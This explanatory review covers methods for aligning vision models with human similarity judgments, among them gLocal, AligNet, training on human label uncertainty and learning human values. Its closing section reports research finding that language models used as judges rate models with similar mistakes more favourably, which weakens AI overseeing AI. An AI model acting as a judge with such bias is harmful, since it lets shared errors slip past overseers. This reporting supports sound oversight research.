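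They began with the kind of linear transformation described earlier, fitted only to make a network's choices match people's. It made CLIP much more human-like but less useful. They measured usefulness mainly by few-shot learning, in which a simple classifier learns new classes from a few labeled examples, here five per class. CLIP's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. The transformation had disrupted the fine structure of the representation, so that only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbor.

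Their solution, the gLocal transform, chooses the table of weights W that minimizes

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is small when the transformed features predict people's choices. L_local is small when each ImageNet photograph stays close to the photographs it was close to before the transformation. The last term penalizes W for differing from cI, which multiplies every feature by the same number. The constants α and λ set the relative weights of the three terms.

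The table gives the results for one version of CLIP. In the anomaly test, a method must pick out images that don't belong to a given class. The score is the percentage chance that the method rates such an image as stranger than a normal one.

| | Original | Fitted only to human choices | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
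| Anomaly detection | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

Two networks can therefore be equally human-like by odd-one-out accuracy and differ by 22 points in few-shot learning. The gain from gLocal was largest on tasks with broad categories. On a test with thirteen such categories, where the test images showed kinds of object that were not in the examples, this CLIP model improved from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the hundred narrow classes of CIFAR-100, it improved by less than a point, and two other CLIP models got slightly worse. Networks trained on ImageNet improved on the broad categories but almost nowhere else.

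The researchers also fitted the transform to deliberately wrong choices, in which the odd one out was never the image people had picked. Performance then stayed the same or fell substantially, so the benefit seems to come from the content of the human judgments.

### How AligNet works

A linear transformation can only reweight and mix the features a network already has. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts the networks' weights. Changing millions of weights takes far more judgments than people can provide, so the paper's method, AligNet, uses a model of human judgment to generate the judgments.

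The researchers start with a teacher, the image-processing part of a large SigLIP model, and fit a linear transformation of its features to the THINGS choices. They use estimated probabilities instead of single answers as targets. If people would pair the dog with the cat 60% of the time, the target for that pairing is 60%, because a triplet that divides people gives different information from one on which they all agree. The fitted teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on test data, against an estimated maximum of 66.7%.

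Next, the teacher generates the judgments. The researchers sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters by the teacher's representations and draw triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they record the probability the teacher gives to each of the three possible pairs. They can produce as many triplets this way as they like.

Finally, they fine-tune other models, the students, on these probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, training reduces

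Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher's probabilities are .7, .2 and .1, and the student's are .4, .3 and .3. The sum is then about .20, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. A further penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values, for the same reason that gLocal preserves neighbors.

To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Its coarse triplets mix very different categories, fine triplets stay within one category, and class-boundary triplets test whether an image falls outside a category. The last column gives the average agreement between one participant and the majority of the others.

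| Triplets | Original models | After AligNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on coarse triplets, as the researchers had predicted. In one model, for instance, lizards were close to some plants and fruits before fine-tuning, because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds, but were close to other animals afterward. The student models exceed the human score on coarse triplets because that score averages individual participants, whose answers include lapses and personal quirks.

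The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three pairs, and people's uncertainty by how long they took to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two ranged from −.01 to .18 for the original models and from .48 to .51 for the students.

### Gains on other tasks

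AligNet improved one-shot learning, where a classifier sees a single example of each class, in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten image collections. DINOv2's accuracy on pet photographs rose to 2.7 times its original level. AligNet also improved every model's results on four tests of distribution shift, in which the test images come from different subgroups than the training images. For example, a model might learn the category "dog" from terriers and then be tested on poodles. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

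The Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), says the models "exhibit no loss in performance". That is stronger than the paper's result, since eight of the 40 one-shot comparisons showed no improvement.

It is also hard to know how much of AligNet's gain comes from human judgments. Its teacher is a powerful model trained on images with text, and a weaker student could learn useful things from it that are unrelated to the THINGS choices. The gLocal results suggest that the human data contribute something, since that method has no teacher. But gLocal's average few-shot gains were only about one to two points, so human judgments may not account for all of AligNet's larger improvements.

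### Training on human uncertainty

Disagreement among people can be useful for training even without similarity judgments. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 labels for 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, about 51 per photograph. If 35 of 50 people call a blurry animal a cat and 15 call it a dog, the training target becomes 70% cat and 30% dog, instead of the 100% cat used in ordinary training.

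The researchers trained eight convolutional networks on these targets and, for comparison, on the ordinary labels. The human targets raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs. On the least familiar test set, which included zebras under the label "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The human targets also made the networks much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones.

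For most of the networks, using one average human label distribution per class, instead of one per image, still gave much of the improvement on new photographs. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and needs no extra human data, did slightly better than the human distributions for two of the eight networks.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, training on human labels gave some protection against a simple adversarial attack but almost none against a stronger one. It raised accuracy under the simple attack for five of the eight networks, in one case from 24% to 35%. The stronger attack, which alters the image in many small steps, reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human labels.

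### A U-shaped relation

If human-like representations help, the most human-like of the existing models should also be the best at learning from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted something more complicated. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by answering questions such as whether the object is closer to a cat than to a car. For a fraction ε of the questions, the student's own representation would give the opposite answer. Each answer then provides

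C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C. With perfect agreement, C is 1. If ε is .1, C is .53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. If ε is .5, the answers are useless. If ε is .9, C is .53 again, because a student who knows that the answers are usually reversed can reverse them back. Learning should therefore be easiest at very high or very low agreement and hardest in between.

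The researchers compared 491 vision models with people's similarity ratings for the six sets of photographs from Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths. Few-shot learning followed a U shape, with the models most and least similar to people doing better than those in between. Accuracy on difficult images followed the same pattern, as the table shows for groups of five models.

| Test images | Most human-like | Nearest the average | Least human-like |
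|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Groups of five are small and may also differ in general ability. After the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, a model's distance from average similarity correlated with its accuracy on these three sets at only .17 to .24, which accounts for about 3% to 6% of the variation. For one-shot learning, it accounted for about 20%. The relation also weakened for pictures unlike those in the similarity ratings, such as handwritten digits.

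The results don't quite test the theory, either. In the theory, the low point of the U is at 50% agreement, and learning improves below it because the student can reverse the answers. In the experiment, the low point is near the average of the 491 models, which need not be 50%. The high scores at the unaligned end may instead come from one family of models, BEiT. All the BEiT models had very low similarity to people but learned well from few examples, presumably for reasons unrelated to reversed answers. They support the researchers' more cautious conclusion that human-like representations are often sufficient for good few-shot learning but not necessary.

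### When human-like perception does not help

Some changes that make models more accurate also make them less human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared transformers' responses with people's judgments of distorted pictures. Larger models, longer training and more heavily altered training images usually raise classification accuracy, but all three lowered the match with people. Altered training images may lower it because they teach a network to give the same label despite the alteration, whereas the human judgments depend on noticing distortions.

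The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the kind of human judgment used. NIGHTS contains about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images that mostly show the same sort of thing but differ in pose, layout, color or the number of objects. Fine-tuning on these triplets made vision models better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons but usually worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning on the same number of THINGS triplets made them worse at counting. People's odd-one-out choices for THINGS depend mainly on what the objects are, so they contain little information about how many there are.

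Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that human representations may not help in fields where people perform poorly, such as predicting how proteins fold. A protein-folding model should represent the physical forces involved, whether or not its representations resemble those in human perception.

### Can people anticipate human-like errors?

The argument about trust is that users can't check every answer a model gives, so they need to know when it is likely to be wrong. If it fails on the images that people find hard, users can treat their own difficulty as a warning. When a photograph of a bear is blurred, for example, they know to check the model's answer. If a model calls a clear photograph of a bear a book, users get no such warning, and they may stop relying on the model even where it is accurate.

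Vision research supports parts of this argument. AligNet's student models were more uncertain about triplets that took people longer to judge, and networks trained on human label distributions were less confident when they were wrong. Both properties would help a user who can see a model's confidence. But the AligNet result is about similarity judgments, which have no right answer, so it doesn't establish that the student models' uncertainty would identify wrong labels.

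In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested whether people can predict what happens inside a model. They showed people what activates one of a model's features and asked where that feature would respond in a new image. People did this better for models trained on labels than for self-supervised and foundation models. As described earlier, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that people located features more accurately in models that matched people's broad similarity judgments, though it compared only six models.

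Predicting where a feature responds is very different from predicting which answers will be wrong. None of the vision experiments described so far asked people to predict a model's mistakes and then measured whether they relied on it more wisely. The claim that human-like models deserve more trust is plausible, but it will remain mostly untested until someone runs such an experiment with equally accurate models.

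Users who can anticipate a model's errors may still fail to notice them. Suppose blur makes a bear look like a dog to both the user and the model. The user may know that blur can cause errors, but looking at the photograph again won't reveal this one, because the model's answer matches what the user sees. If the model had answered "book", the user would have rejected it immediately. Familiar errors may therefore make people more comfortable with a model while making its individual mistakes harder to catch.

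### Learning human values

A more ambitious argument is that a system needs a human-like view of the world to learn what people value. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested a simple version of this argument with text instead of images. They used written descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on morality and other values, and judged how similar the actions were to one another.

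The learner was a small program that predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. The similarities came from one of twenty models, of which sixteen were text-embedding models and four were GPT models. At each of 1,000 steps, the learner chose one of ten available actions and received a slightly noisy version of that action's human rating. The researchers counted how often it chose actions rated below 50. After training it on 25 of the actions, they tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

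A small case shows why similarity matters here. Suppose the program has learned about two actions whose ratings are y₁ and y₂ points away from a neutral 50. Under the researchers' simplifying assumptions, its prediction for a new action is

ŷ = c_new (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c_old)

where c_new is the similarity of the new action to each old one, and c_old is the similarity between the two old ones. Say that stealing candy is rated 30 and picking a pocket 10, so y₁ is −20 and y₂ is −40, and that c_old is .5. If the program represents shoplifting as similar to both (c_new = .6), it predicts −24, or a rating of 26. If it represents shoplifting as a quite different sort of act (c_new = .1), it predicts 46 and may well try it.

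Programs with more human-like similarities earned higher ratings and chose fewer harmful actions, both while learning and on the new actions. This held for all ten values tested except the difficulty of an action, where human-like similarities had no significant effect on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends too much on the individual. As a control, they had the program learn the number of characters in each description, and human similarities were not the best choice for that. In simulations, a program using similarities too far from the true ones did worse than one that ignored similarity altogether.

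The design is fairly clean because the language models affected the program only through their similarity tables, so a more capable model couldn't help in any other way. Still, the experiment tests whether a system can learn people's ratings quickly. Because the researchers built the program to seek high ratings, the experiment can't show whether a system that understands human values would act on them, which is a large part of the concern in AI safety. The raters were also English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging their answers hides any disagreement about values.

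Vision results support this argument only indirectly. Both gLocal and AligNet helped models learn from very few examples, so a human-like similarity structure can make human categories easier to learn. Wynn and colleagues note that, apart from objectives such as fairness, an image classifier has no clear set of values to learn beyond doing its task. They describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient for learning values.

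### The case for different mistakes

Human-like errors are valuable in a model meant to predict people. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has to infer what nearby human drivers will do. A car that knows which objects those drivers are likely to misjudge can prepare for their mistakes, but it should not misjudge the objects itself. The AligNet researchers acknowledge that, because human judgment is flawed, perfect agreement with people "may not always be desirable".

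The argument is strongest when a person and a model check each other. Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 images correctly, and an expert examines every image that only one of them got right.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 80 |
| Only one right | 32 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 20 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0 | 1 |

If the expert is always correct, the observers with independent errors end up with at least 96 correct labels. The observers with identical errors still have 80, since they never disagree and the expert has nothing to examine. In general, for two observers who are each 80% accurate,

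share both wrong = .04 + .16κ

A partner with a κ of .4 would share 10.4 errors per hundred images, and one with a κ of .2 would share 7.2. On most of the benchmarks described earlier, people agree with one another more than they agree with models. If accuracy is equal, a model may therefore be a better second opinion than another person because it is less human-like.

Diversity also has drawbacks. The independent observers need an expert for 32 images, and without one they could not tell who is right. A partner who is often wrong is also of limited use, however unusual the mistakes. One with 50% accuracy and independent errors would leave 10 images that both get wrong and 50 for the expert to examine. When both observers are wrong, they may give different labels, which still alerts the expert, so misclassification agreement matters here as well as error consistency.

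### Models that share one another's mistakes

The same reasoning applies when AI systems check each other, which developers increasingly rely on because people can't review everything the systems produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency to study this in language models. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that two models give to each option of a multiple-choice question. For one question, observed agreement is

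Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

summed over the options *o*. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. The researchers average it over all the questions. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has *m* options, the agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

CAPA then corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency, but it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Oddly, two identical models have a CAPA of 0 if they give 50% probability to each of two options on every question, because answers drawn from them would match only half the time.

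The researchers applied CAPA to 130 language models, divided into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, so that shared ancestry would not explain the result. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

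Nine language models judged free-form answers from other models without seeing the correct answers, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlations were .35 to .65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

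In a further experiment, larger models were trained on labels from smaller ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −.85, but it shrank to −.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes causation, since nobody has a good way to make a model's mistakes less typical without also making it less capable.

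This trend comes from comparing language models with one another, so it doesn't mean that they are becoming more like people. But training many vision models on the same human judgments could make their errors more alike. AligNet made the internal representations of models trained in different ways much more similar, and earlier comparisons found that networks with similar representations tend to share errors. Two AligNet models might therefore be worse at catching each other's mistakes than two ordinary models of the same accuracy. Whether this drawback outweighs the benefit of the errors that fine-tuning removes would depend on the task. Researchers could find out by reporting error consistency along with accuracy, before and after alignment.
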